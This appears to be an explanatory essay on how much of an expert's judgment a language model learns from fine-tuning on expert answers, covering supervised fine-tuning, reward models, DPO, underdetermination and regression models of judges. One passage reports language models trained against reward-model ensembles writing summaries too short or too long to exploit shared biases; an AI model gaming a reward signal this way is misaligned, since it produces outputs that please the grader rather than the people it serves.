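# Fine-Tuning on Expert Answers: How Much of the Judgment Behind Them a Model Learns

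## Fine-tuning, expert answers and the parts of a judgment

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When specialists supply the examples, each one pairs a case with an expert answer, such as a radiologist's label on a scan, an editor's verdict on a manuscript or a lawyer's written reply. Companies and researchers use the method to make a general language model act more like a particular kind of professional. The examples record what the expert chose, but rarely how much weight the expert gave each consideration, how sure the expert was, which other answers the expert rejected, or why. How much of this a model can learn from the answers alone is partly an open question, and it differs from one part of the judgment to the next.

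In a hypothetical example, two journal editors score every manuscript from 0 to 10 on originality and on rigour, and accept it if its weighted total is at least 6. Editor P uses attribute weights (how much each consideration counts in a decision) of 0.7 for originality and 0.3 for rigour. Editor Q reverses these weights.

| Manuscript | Originality | Rigour | P's total | Q's total | P's answer | Q's answer |
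|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | accept | reject |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 | reject | accept |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7.7 | 7.3 | accept | accept |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | reject | reject |

The two totals differ by 0.4 times the gap between originality and rigour, so P and Q disagree only on manuscripts where that gap is large enough to put one total above the threshold and the other below it.

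Real reviewers differ in this way. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, reports that reviewers weight criteria differently when combining them into one verdict, even under identical instructions. Lee cites an analysis of 32,546 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which a one-point change in the methods score was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with 1.4 points for innovation. NIH reviewers as a group look more like Q than P. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, use a simplified model of the review process to estimate that nearly 16% of paper decisions at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, would change if every reviewer combined the criteria as the reviewers do collectively.

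Kitch and Shah also give reasons not to take numbers like 0.7 and 0.3 too literally. They prove that when evaluators don't follow a linear formula, a researcher who fits one to an unbalanced sample can get the order of importance backwards. They also cite a 2025 study by Keswani and colleagues in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules when asked who should get priority for a kidney. P and Q are therefore an easy case, because each follows a simple rule exactly.

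### Training on answers

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a developer runs the model over a vast collection of writing and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability it gives to each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, about John McCain and about a deadline in an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

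Pretraining also teaches a model many things that nobody wants it to repeat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Fine-tuning on chosen answers is a way to select from what the model learned in pretraining.

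The plainest version is supervised fine-tuning. As Lambert explains, it keeps the loss function of pretraining (the number that training tries to lower) and leaves the prompt out of the sum, so that only the response counts:

loss = −log p(expert's answer | case)

Suppose editor P's recorded answer for manuscript A is "accept", and the model currently gives "accept" a probability of 0.40. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.92. Each training step adjusts the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. It is 0.36 at a probability of 0.70, 0.05 at 0.95, and zero only at 1. If "accept" and "reject" are the only options, the upward push on the raw score for "accept" equals one minus its probability, so the push shrinks from 0.60 at the start to 0.05 when the probability reaches 0.95. For a written reply, the total loss is the sum of the losses for each token.

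The calculation uses nothing else about P. "Accept" is a hard label, a single chosen answer. A soft label would give a probability for each possible answer, say 0.8 for accepting and 0.2 for rejecting, and would preserve some of P's doubt. *REALM* (2026), which proposes a way to handle unreliable annotators, describes standard supervised fine-tuning as ignoring who gave each label and treating all labels as equally reliable. If a developer pools P's and Q's decisions in one file without names, the probability that minimises the loss on manuscript A is 0.5, which is neither editor's view.

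### Training on comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, point out. Developers therefore collect preference pairs: two candidate answers with a record of which one the expert preferred. From these they train a reward model, usually a pretrained language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single score, s. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

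P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the editors' totals serve as scores and the editors choose with the noise that the formula assumes. P's totals of 7.5 for manuscript A and 5.9 for B differ by 1.6, so P picks A over B with probability 0.83. For Q the difference is −1.6 and the probability is 0.17. As before, training lowers the negative log probability of the recorded choice. Adding 3 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference. Score differences are therefore identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them uniquely, but the absolute level of the scores is not.

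In reinforcement learning, the language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them in the expert's place, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT from GPT-3 this way, using demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and comparisons for 33,000. In a preliminary test, labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had. This suggests that the model learned preferences the labelers shared more than any one labeler's quirks, which is useful for a chatbot but less useful for someone trying to copy editor P.

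Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known exact formula that gives, for any reward function, the model that earns the most reward while staying close to a fixed reference model. They rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the model. The score of an answer becomes β × log(its probability under the model in training ÷ its probability under the reference model), plus a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. With β at 1, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.8. DPO makes bigger updates on some pairs than on others, but the size depends on how wrongly the model currently orders the pair,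 not on how strongly the expert preferred one answer. As Lambert notes, plain DPO gives every preference pair equal weight, whether the choice was obvious or a toss-up.

### What a judgment contains

An expert's judgment produces the answer, and it has parts that a training file may or may not preserve. One part is the weight given to each attribute, 0.7 and 0.3 for editor P. Another is confidence, the probability the expert assigns to the answer being right. P rejects manuscript B with a score of 5.9 and manuscript D with a score of 3.7. One more point for rigour would have got B accepted, and P presumably knows how close it was, but the file records both decisions only as "reject".

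Another part of the judgment is the rejected alternatives, the answers that the expert considered and decided against. P may have almost asked for a revision of B, or may never have considered asking for one, and a bare "reject" is compatible with both. The last part is the expert's reasons. P might think that other people can repair a weak method, but that nobody can supply a missing idea.

Reasons are the part of a judgment that people most often try to write down, but a written account loses much of the reasoning. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), on training a model with an expert's written reasoning about creative work, treats any such transcript as lossy and deliberately leaves out three kinds of knowledge: gut reactions to a sentence, personal taste, and working habits such as writing the ending first. Interviews can draw out more. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia*, a study of how primary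 care doctors and gastroenterologists think about that procedure, used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out knowledge that people use without stating it. In the study's version, the interviewer keeps the doctor talking about one recent, routine case. A list of which patients had a gastroscopy would contain almost none of what these interviews reveal.

The editors' example takes the scores for originality and rigour as given, but much of a real editor's skill lies in reading forty pages and recognising that the rigour deserves a 4.

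### What would count as learning it

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of P's verdicts. The minimum standard for success is that the model gives the same answers as P on new manuscripts from the same stream of submissions. The developer can measure this with an ordinary held-out test, which uses cases kept back from training. This is useful, but if nearly all submissions look like C and D, a model that had learned Q's rule would pass too.

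A harder test uses separating cases, where two judgments that agreed on all earlier cases lead to different answers. If the record so far contains only manuscripts like C and D, then A is a separating case for P and Q. Separating cases can also distinguish an editor's judgment from a rule the model might have learned instead, such as accepting abstracts that contain the phrase "for the first time". The phrase tends to accompany originality, but an author with nothing new to report can also use it.

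The most demanding standard requires the model to contain internal quantities that play the same role as the expert's. For P, something in the network would have to act as the attribute weight on originality, so that a researcher who lowered it from 0.7 to 0.3 and raised the corresponding weight on rigour would get Q's verdicts. A model could pass every separating case anyone tried and still have no such weights, only a set of narrower rules that happens to cover those cases.

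Which standard matters depends on how the model will be used. A journal that wants to sort routine submissions needs only matching answers on similar cases. Someone who wants to know what P would think of a kind of paper that doesn't exist yet needs at least matching answers on the separating cases, and would have much more reason to trust the model if the internal quantities matched too.

### Two opposed claims

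Practitioners disagree about how much a model can learn from expert answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, is sceptical: "Imitation copies the answer key. It does not learn to grade." His example is a search agent that he fine-tuned on thousands of expert traces, in which a person searched, found the results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. On a real question, the agent ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma argues that more traces wouldn't have helped, because nobody can demonstrate every situation in which a second search is worthwhile, and because even a perfect imitator is only as good as its demonstrator. In his view, supervised fine-tuning teaches form, while judgment comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the results of the model's own attempts.

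The first of those arguments is too broad, because every fine-tuned model meets cases outside its training set and gives some answer to them. The issue is which rule the model carries over, and a finite set of examples can sometimes settle that. The ceiling matters to someone who wants a better searcher than the person who made the traces, but not to someone who wants to reproduce editor P's judgment. The agent is harder to dismiss, since it had the examples and still didn't learn when to stop. Verma also reports a limitation of his preferred remedy, reinforcement learning. In his own measurements, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries fell by about three. The training mostly improved abilities that the model already had.

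Sarah Su and colleagues at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, make the opposite claim in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a post published by Thinking Machines in June 2026. Bridgewater's investors can easily tell that a news story about new China tariffs matters to them and one about Trump's claim to Greenland doesn't, but they struggle to explain how they can tell. The team argue that a prompt can convey only the intuition an expert can put into words, whereas with fine-tuning "the training process lets the model develop its own judgment". Their evidence is accuracy on held-out documents from the same tasks, which measures whether the model gives the same answers as the experts on similar cases. Thinking Machines makes the training service they used.

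*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) gives some support to the premise the two methods share, that what experts do can reflect knowledge they cannot put into words. It reports that language models, prompted with records of expert behaviour, wrote out knowledge that improved decisions and narrowed the gap between novices and experts, and that it did so better than what the experts wrote themselves. The experiment used prompting, with no fine-tuning.

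Part of the disagreement comes from a difference in procedure. Verma's complaint is about supervised fine-tuning, whereas the Bridgewater team used reinforcement learning on labels that experts had partly corrected. This difference matters less when a model answers "accept" or "reject" directly. If the model earns 1 for matching P's label and 0 otherwise, its average reward on manuscript A is the probability it gives to "accept". This is the same 0.40 whose logarithm went into the supervised loss, and both procedures push it towards 1. Reinforcement learning can do more when the model reasons at length before it answers, because it strengthens whatever reasoning tends to end at P's label. But the model produces that reasoning itself, and the label is still the only thing in the procedure that came from P.

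## How evidence leaves answers open, and answers leave judgments open

When editor P assesses a manuscript, P goes from evidence to an answer. The same evidence can support different answers, since two competent editors can read the same paper and give opposite verdicts. A model fine-tuned on P's answers has to infer the judgment behind them, and more than one judgment can fit, since two editors who care about different things can give the same verdicts on hundreds of papers. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases where the available evidence fits more than one conclusion. They have mostly studied the step from evidence to answer, but much of their work also applies to the step from answers to judgment, where the answers are the evidence.

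### From evidence to answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with a shopping example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If we know only this, we can rule out that they bought six oranges, but we can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist working around 1900, noticed a related problem in testing theories. A hypothesis predicts an observation only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed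 another planet, Vulcan, but in that case the mechanics was wrong. W. V. O. Quine, an American philosopher, later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that a person can keep any belief by changing enough others. People prefer simple revisions that change as little as possible, but Quine attributed that preference to human psychology rather than to the evidence.

Underdetermination is transient if further evidence would settle the matter, and permanent if no possible evidence would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan complained that writers who drew radical conclusions about science tended to establish a weak form of underdetermination and then argue as if they had established a strong one. It is easy to make the same mistake about language models.

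In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn lists five qualities that scientists agree a good theory should have and that they use to choose between rivals: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new findings. Each criterion is imprecise, so people can differ about how it applies to a case, and the criteria often conflict. Even accuracy alone may not settle the choice, because each theory can be more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for weight changes in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory first had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

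Ptolemy's astronomy was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler if astronomers counted the circles needed to describe the planets' rough motions, because it used one per planet and Ptolemy's used two. The systems were about equally simple if astronomers counted the labour of computing a planet's position, which was their actual work.

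Kuhn's scientists, like editors P and Q, agree on which criteria matter but disagree on how much each one matters. The imprecision he describes in the criteria corresponds to uncertainty about whether a paper's rigour deserves a 4 or a 6, and the conflict he describes between criteria corresponds to the attribute weights. When critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology, he replied that the shared criteria are real and limit what a scientist can reasonably choose, though not always to one theory. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) turns this into a formal model in which a scientist grades each rival theory on each criterion and gives every criterion a weight. The grades are qualitative, which is probably closer to how most people judge than the decimals P and Q use.

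Analysts given the same data can still reach different answers. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, of 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other facts that an analysis takes into account.

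The teams disagreed less than the split of twenty to nine suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* notes that no team found a significant negative effect, so the data did rule out some answers. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and attribute much of the spread to an unclear research question, which the teams interpreted differently. If they are right, a more precise question would have brought many of the answers closer together. Either way, each team's odds ratio depends on its choice of covariates and its reading of the question, and a training file that held only the odds ratio would include neither.

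Developers run into the same problem when they train models to follow a model specification, a document that sets out how a company's models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 queries that force a choice between two values, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one example from a summary of the work, a user asks whether an internet company should charge low-income rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured the lower price on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability. The researchers scored each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it) and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000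 queries.

Models from four companies don't all follow the same document, so this total is a poor measure of how much any one specification leaves open. The five OpenAI models in the study are a better test, because they share a published specification. Three models, including one of the five, judged whether each response complied with it. In a sample of queries where the five disagreed strongly, all five responses were judged compliant 17.9% of the time, which means the specification allowed several quite different answers. In one such case, a user asks how to build weapons for self-defence. All five models refuse, but only some suggest other ways to stay safe, and the specification gives no basis for ranking these replies.

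All five failed on 5.1% of the queries in that sample, against 1.1% of randomly chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found two causes. Sometimes principles contradict each other. If a request is risky but might serve legitimate research, refusing it breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and complying breaks a safety rule. In other cases a principle is ambiguous, such as the instruction to take an objective point of view on a question like the pricing one, where any stance favours somebody. The judges also disagreed. Each pair reached the same verdict on about 68% to 77% of responses, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model wrote a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked, OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4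 Sonnet failed it because of the omissions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute only part of the divergence to gaps in the specification, since pretraining data and training procedures also shape how a model behaves. These other factors have more influence where the specification has gaps. On queries with high disagreement, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency.

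### From answers to judgments

Editor P gives originality an attribute weight of 0.7 and rigour 0.3, and editor Q does the reverse. Suppose a journal records which manuscript each editor prefers in a long series of pairs, and one manuscript in every pair scores higher on both attributes. For example, manuscript C scores 8 for originality and 7 for rigour, while D scores 4 and 3. Any editor who cares at all about both attributes prefers C. P and Q would therefore produce identical files, and another ten thousand pairs of this kind would not help anyone tell which file came from which editor.

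Editors P and Q disagree about manuscripts A and B. A is more original (9 against 5) and B is more rigorous (8 against 4), so P picks A and Q picks B. But the editors can agree even when one manuscript is more original and the other more rigorous. If one manuscript is 3 points more original than another and 1 point less rigorous, P's total is higher by 1.8 and Q's by 0.2, so both editors prefer it. They disagree only if the loss in rigour is between 3/7 and 7/3 of the gain in originality.

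The general argument has four steps:

1. The training loss depends on the cases and the expert's answers, and on nothing else about the expert.
2. Different judgments can give the same answers on every case in the training file.
3. Models that have learned these different judgments can therefore fit the file equally well, and the file gives no reason to prefer one of them.
4. Training still ends with a single model, so something other than the expert's answers settles which judgment it has learned.

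Researchers usually call these influences the model's inductive biases, or more plainly, its prior leanings. They include the network's design, its parameters after pretraining, the random numbers that start the training process, and the order of the examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and DPO, the loss depends only on what is in the file. A developer can add a confidence or a written reason to each answer, but the loss will still depend only on the file. If any rule counts as a judgment, then different judgments can trivially agree on a whole file, because someone could always invent a rule that copies P on every recorded case and rejects everything else. This becomes a practical problem when P has a rival that a model might easily learn, and when the journal will later receive manuscripts on which the two rules differ.

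Laudan's complaint applies to the conclusion. If the argument works, P's answers so far do not determine which judgment the model learns. The model may still learn the right one if its leanings happen to favor it, and more answers might determine which one it learns.

A reward model with only two parameters shows how leanings can decide the outcome. The parameters act as attribute weights. One multiplies a manuscript's originality, the other multiplies its rigour, and the sum is the score. The training file contains two pairs. In one, the preferred manuscript is ahead by 4 points on originality and 1 on rigour, and in the other it is ahead by 1 on originality and 4 on rigour. P and Q agree on both pairs. If both parameters start at zero, training raises them by equal amounts, so originality and rigour end up with the same weight. The model then gives A and B the same score, so it has learned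 neither editor's preference between them.

Now suppose the parameters start at 2.1 and 0.9, which is P's weighting multiplied by three. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model already gives both recorded choices a probability above 0.996, so training hardly changes the parameters and the model ranks A above B. Starting at 0.9 and 2.1, in Q's proportions, gives exactly the same loss on the file. Training again changes little, but the model ranks B above A. Extremely long training would slowly pull all three versions towards equal parameters, but that is due to the training method and has nothing to do with what P or Q thinks.

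### What trained models do

Researchers have found the same thing in real models, which have many more parameters than this one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The models in each set differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random parts of training. They did about equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, but their results diverged on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with similar held-out performance. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere.

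D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. Their example is a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the images included the doctors' judgment. A model that used the ink would do better on a held-out test than one that used only the skin, so retraining with a different seed should produce the same defect. With underspecification, the good and bad rules do equally well on the held-out test, and the seed can determine which one the model learns.

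Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this on reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 did almost equally well on held-out data from the same source as their training data. At the middle size, the models identified the reply that people had found more helpful 68.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

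The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 16 candidate outputs. Two models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time, both for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. A model also scored its chosen outputs much higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Models from the same run gave scores closer to its own. When the researchers used one reward model to train a language model, the reward models disagreed even more about its outputs.

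Some of this disagreement is unsurprising. Two models that are each right about 69% of the time can be wrong on different cases, so they may have disagreed on the familiar data too. Choosing one winner from 16 candidates is also a demanding test of agreement, because several may be almost equally good. But neither point explains why models from the same pretraining run agreed more. All the models for a given task learned from the same human preferences, but those preferences left open part of what the models learned, and that part depended on the parameters each model started with. The effect persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how strong the effect is in them.

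Preference pairs also don't determine the absolute level of a reward model's scores for each prompt. This is harmless in a single model, but it makes the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

They wanted comparable scores so that they could combine reward models into ensembles, which they hoped would reduce errors. Ensembles of five did better than single models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members came from the same run. The ensembles still failed where all five members made similar mistakes. Language models trained against them wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for general quality. Comparing several models can therefore expose a bias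 only if it varies between them.

Since then, researchers have proposed more varied combinations that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including a single network with several scoring parts, reward models that average the parameters of others trained under different conditions, and designs that send different prompts to different specialised components. The review still lists systematic bias as a weakness of single reward models, and none of these methods adds information about what people were thinking when they made the comparisons.

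### Adding separating cases

A developer can ask for harder pairs. If the journal adds A and B, along with P's choice of A, the file no longer fits Q. It also rules out every other editor who uses a weighted total and gives originality less than half the weight. More pairs narrow the range of possible weights further, and researchers estimate attribute weights this way. So the underdetermination in the editors' example was transient, and one well-chosen pair removed much of it.

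This objection is a good one and works in many ordinary cases. Kitch and Shah's estimate of how many conference decisions depend on how reviewers combine the criteria suggests that separating cases are not rare in peer review. Martin Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* makes a similar point about science. When scientists choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well, their choice reveals which other qualities they value in a theory. Similarly, P's verdict on a paper reveals a lot about P when good editors disagree about the paper, and almost nothing when any editor would accept it. A developer who drops the disputed cases to get a cleaner training file would lose the ones that show how P differs from other editors.

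Knowing which cases to add is harder. The pair A and B is easy to construct because the example has only two attributes and one rival to P. A real model might rely on the length of the reference list, the fame of the institution or a phrase like "for the first time" in the abstract. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, which change one thing about an input and check whether the output changes as it should. A developer could delete "for the first time" from an abstract and see whether the verdict flips. This works only for rivals that somebody has thought of. Varied data can also eliminate rivals that nobody has thought of, but only by luck, and the developer can't tell whether that has happened.

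A failed test can also be ambiguous in the way Duhem described. Suppose a model fine-tuned on P's answers prefers B to A. It may have learned Q's attribute weights, or it may have learned P's weights but misjudged manuscript A, scoring its originality 6 when it deserves a 9. A's total would then be 5.4, below B's 5.9. A single wrong answer does not show which explanation is right, but the developer can investigate by testing the model on papers whose degree of originality is obvious.

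### Telling aims from mistakes

The same ambiguity affects any attempt to work out what P wants. P might pick B because P values rigour, or because P was tired and missed what was new in A. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, in one general setting, no amount of observation can separate a person's aims from their errors.

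They describe a person with two components. A reward function R represents the person's aims by giving a number to every action in every situation. A planner p turns those aims into actions and includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. The result is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. An observer who knows π and wants to know the person's aims has to find a planner and a reward function that fit it:

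p(R) = π

For any reward function R, some planner fits the observed policy π, because the observer can always suppose that the planner ignores R and simply produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

It is natural to reply that such explanations are silly and that an observer should prefer simple ones. The main result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Anyone who has a program for π can turn it into a complete explanation with a few more instructions, and the paper gives three ways to do so:

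- The person has no aims (R is zero everywhere), and the planner ignores aims and produces π.
- The person's only aim is to do exactly what π lists, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- The person's only aim is to avoid doing what π lists, and the planner always chooses the worst action.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same choices. If P wants to publish good papers and is fairly competent at choosing them, P's choices also fit an editor who wants to publish bad papers and is incompetent to exactly the same degree. Reversing both the goal and the competence takes hardly any extra code. A realistic explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to include the size of each human bias. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods.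 A realistic explanation would need to specify why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The observer in this proof already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further case could distinguish between the remaining explanations. Behaviour alone can therefore never settle which explanation is correct.

The result matters to someone who wants a model that shares P's aims without P's mistakes, because that person has to tell the two apart. A journal that only wants to predict P's answers can ignore it, since every explanation that fits π predicts the same ones. The result also depends on choices that the proof can't justify. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about the complexity of realistic explanations as a conjecture, supported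 by qualitative arguments.

People do work out one another's aims, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is possible because people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They are fairly optimistic about finding a small set of these assumptions that would let an observer recover the rest with enough data. They also point out that people's accounts of their own values change with something as minor as the order of the questions, so even an observer who asks the expert directly needs assumptions to interpret the answer.

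Developers' methods already contain an assumption of this kind. The Bradley–Terry formula treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If that is true of the editors, even the easy pairs contain some information about their attribute weights. When one manuscript is ahead by 4 points on originality and 1 on rigour, the formula predicts that P will choose the worse manuscript about 4% of the time and Q about 13%. A researcher could therefore tell them apart by repeating the question, or asking many similar ones, and counting the mistakes. But this inference depends on the formula being accurate. If P consistently overrates papers from famous laboratories, a reward model trained on P's choices would treat the bias as something P values. In practice, developers are more likely to make a false assumption about errors than to make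 none.

### Leanings from pretraining

A more optimistic view is that prior leanings do fill the gap, but pretraining provides good ones. Unlike the small reward model above, a pretrained language model doesn't start from zero. Its training text includes book reviews, referee reports and arguments about whether somebody's decision was a mistake or a matter of taste, so it might well supply some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people rely on. D'Amour and colleagues also offer some encouragement, since their findings suggest that pushing a model towards sensible leanings need not reduce its accuracy on familiar cases.

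Pretraining matters, but it doesn't reliably give a model the right leanings. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, five pretraining runs that differed only in their seeds produced reward models with different preferences, and the leanings from those runs were not all equally good for judging helpfulness. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested had also been pretrained on a vast amount of human writing, but they favoured different values when their instructions left a choice open.

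Even a sensible leaning can be wrong for a particular expert. Pretraining text comes from many people, so at most we could expect it to supply something like a typical reviewer's view. In the analysis that Lee cites, NIH reviewers favoured methods over innovation. If a model picked up that emphasis in pretraining and a journal then fine-tuned it on P's easy pairs, the model would probably end up closer to Q than to P, even though it agreed with every answer P had given. Retraining it with other seeds might not reveal the problem, since every copy could have the same leaning, so the journal would have to ask P about pairs like A and B.

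## Weights: how much each consideration counted

Psychologists were estimating experts' attribute weights from their answers, mostly by regression, long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. A researcher collects a few hundred of an expert's decisions, records the cues in each case (the facts the expert could have used), and finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues closest to the decisions. Editor P follows a formula exactly, so a regression on P's totals would return 0.7 for originality and 0.3 for rigour. With a real expert, nobody knows the right weights in advance, so researchers usually check the formula by how well it predicts, which is a poor check on the weights.

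### Formulas that copy a judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) studied formulas of this kind for clinicians. In one of its examples, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre estimates from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. A regression on those estimates gives a model of the psychologist that contains no information about what the callers went on to do. On the diagnostic task that Goldberg analysed, models fitted only to clinicians' judgments were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves, even when he built the models from a small set of cases and tested both on new ones.

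The formula probably does better than P because tiredness and haste don't affect it. Suppose P's weighted total has a correlation of 0.6 with how good the papers turn out to be, and that tiredness and haste add random errors that make up a quarter of the variance in the scores P writes down. The written scores then have a correlation of only 0.52 with quality (0.6 × √0.75). A regression on many of these scores averages out the errors, so the resulting formula has a correlation of nearly 0.6 with quality. The formula does worse than P if P has good reasons for departing from it, such as sometimes spotting a fabricated figure.

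Ten years earlier, another psychologist, Paul Hoffman, had warned against reading such formulas as descriptions of how a clinician thinks. He called them "paramorphic", a word he took from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula can reproduce a clinician's judgments even if the clinician reaches them differently, such as by remembering similar patients.

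Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gave another reason for caution. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and "improper" if they are chosen another way, such as by making them all equal. He presented evidence that improper models also beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes, and that equal weights work well. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's best-known example, which predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

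Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of this work: an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases about as well as the regression that was optimal for the original sample. This is because regression weights partly reflect accidents of that sample. Somebody still has to pick relevant cues and know which direction each one points in. For example, a formula for predicting whether a marriage will last would predict very little if it added how often a couple argues to how often they have sex, instead of subtracting it.

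Dawes's result makes Goldberg's harder to interpret. If equal weights can also beat clinicians, Goldberg's models may have done well because they were consistent, and the clinicians' own weights may have contributed little.

### Why the wrong weights predict well

If manuscripts that score well on one consideration tend to score well on the other, P's and Q's totals are usually close, and the choice of weights rarely changes which manuscript is chosen. The table shows how often two sets of weights would give the higher total to the same manuscript in a random pair, assuming both scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

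| Correlation between originality and rigour | P agrees with equal weights | P agrees with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 92% |

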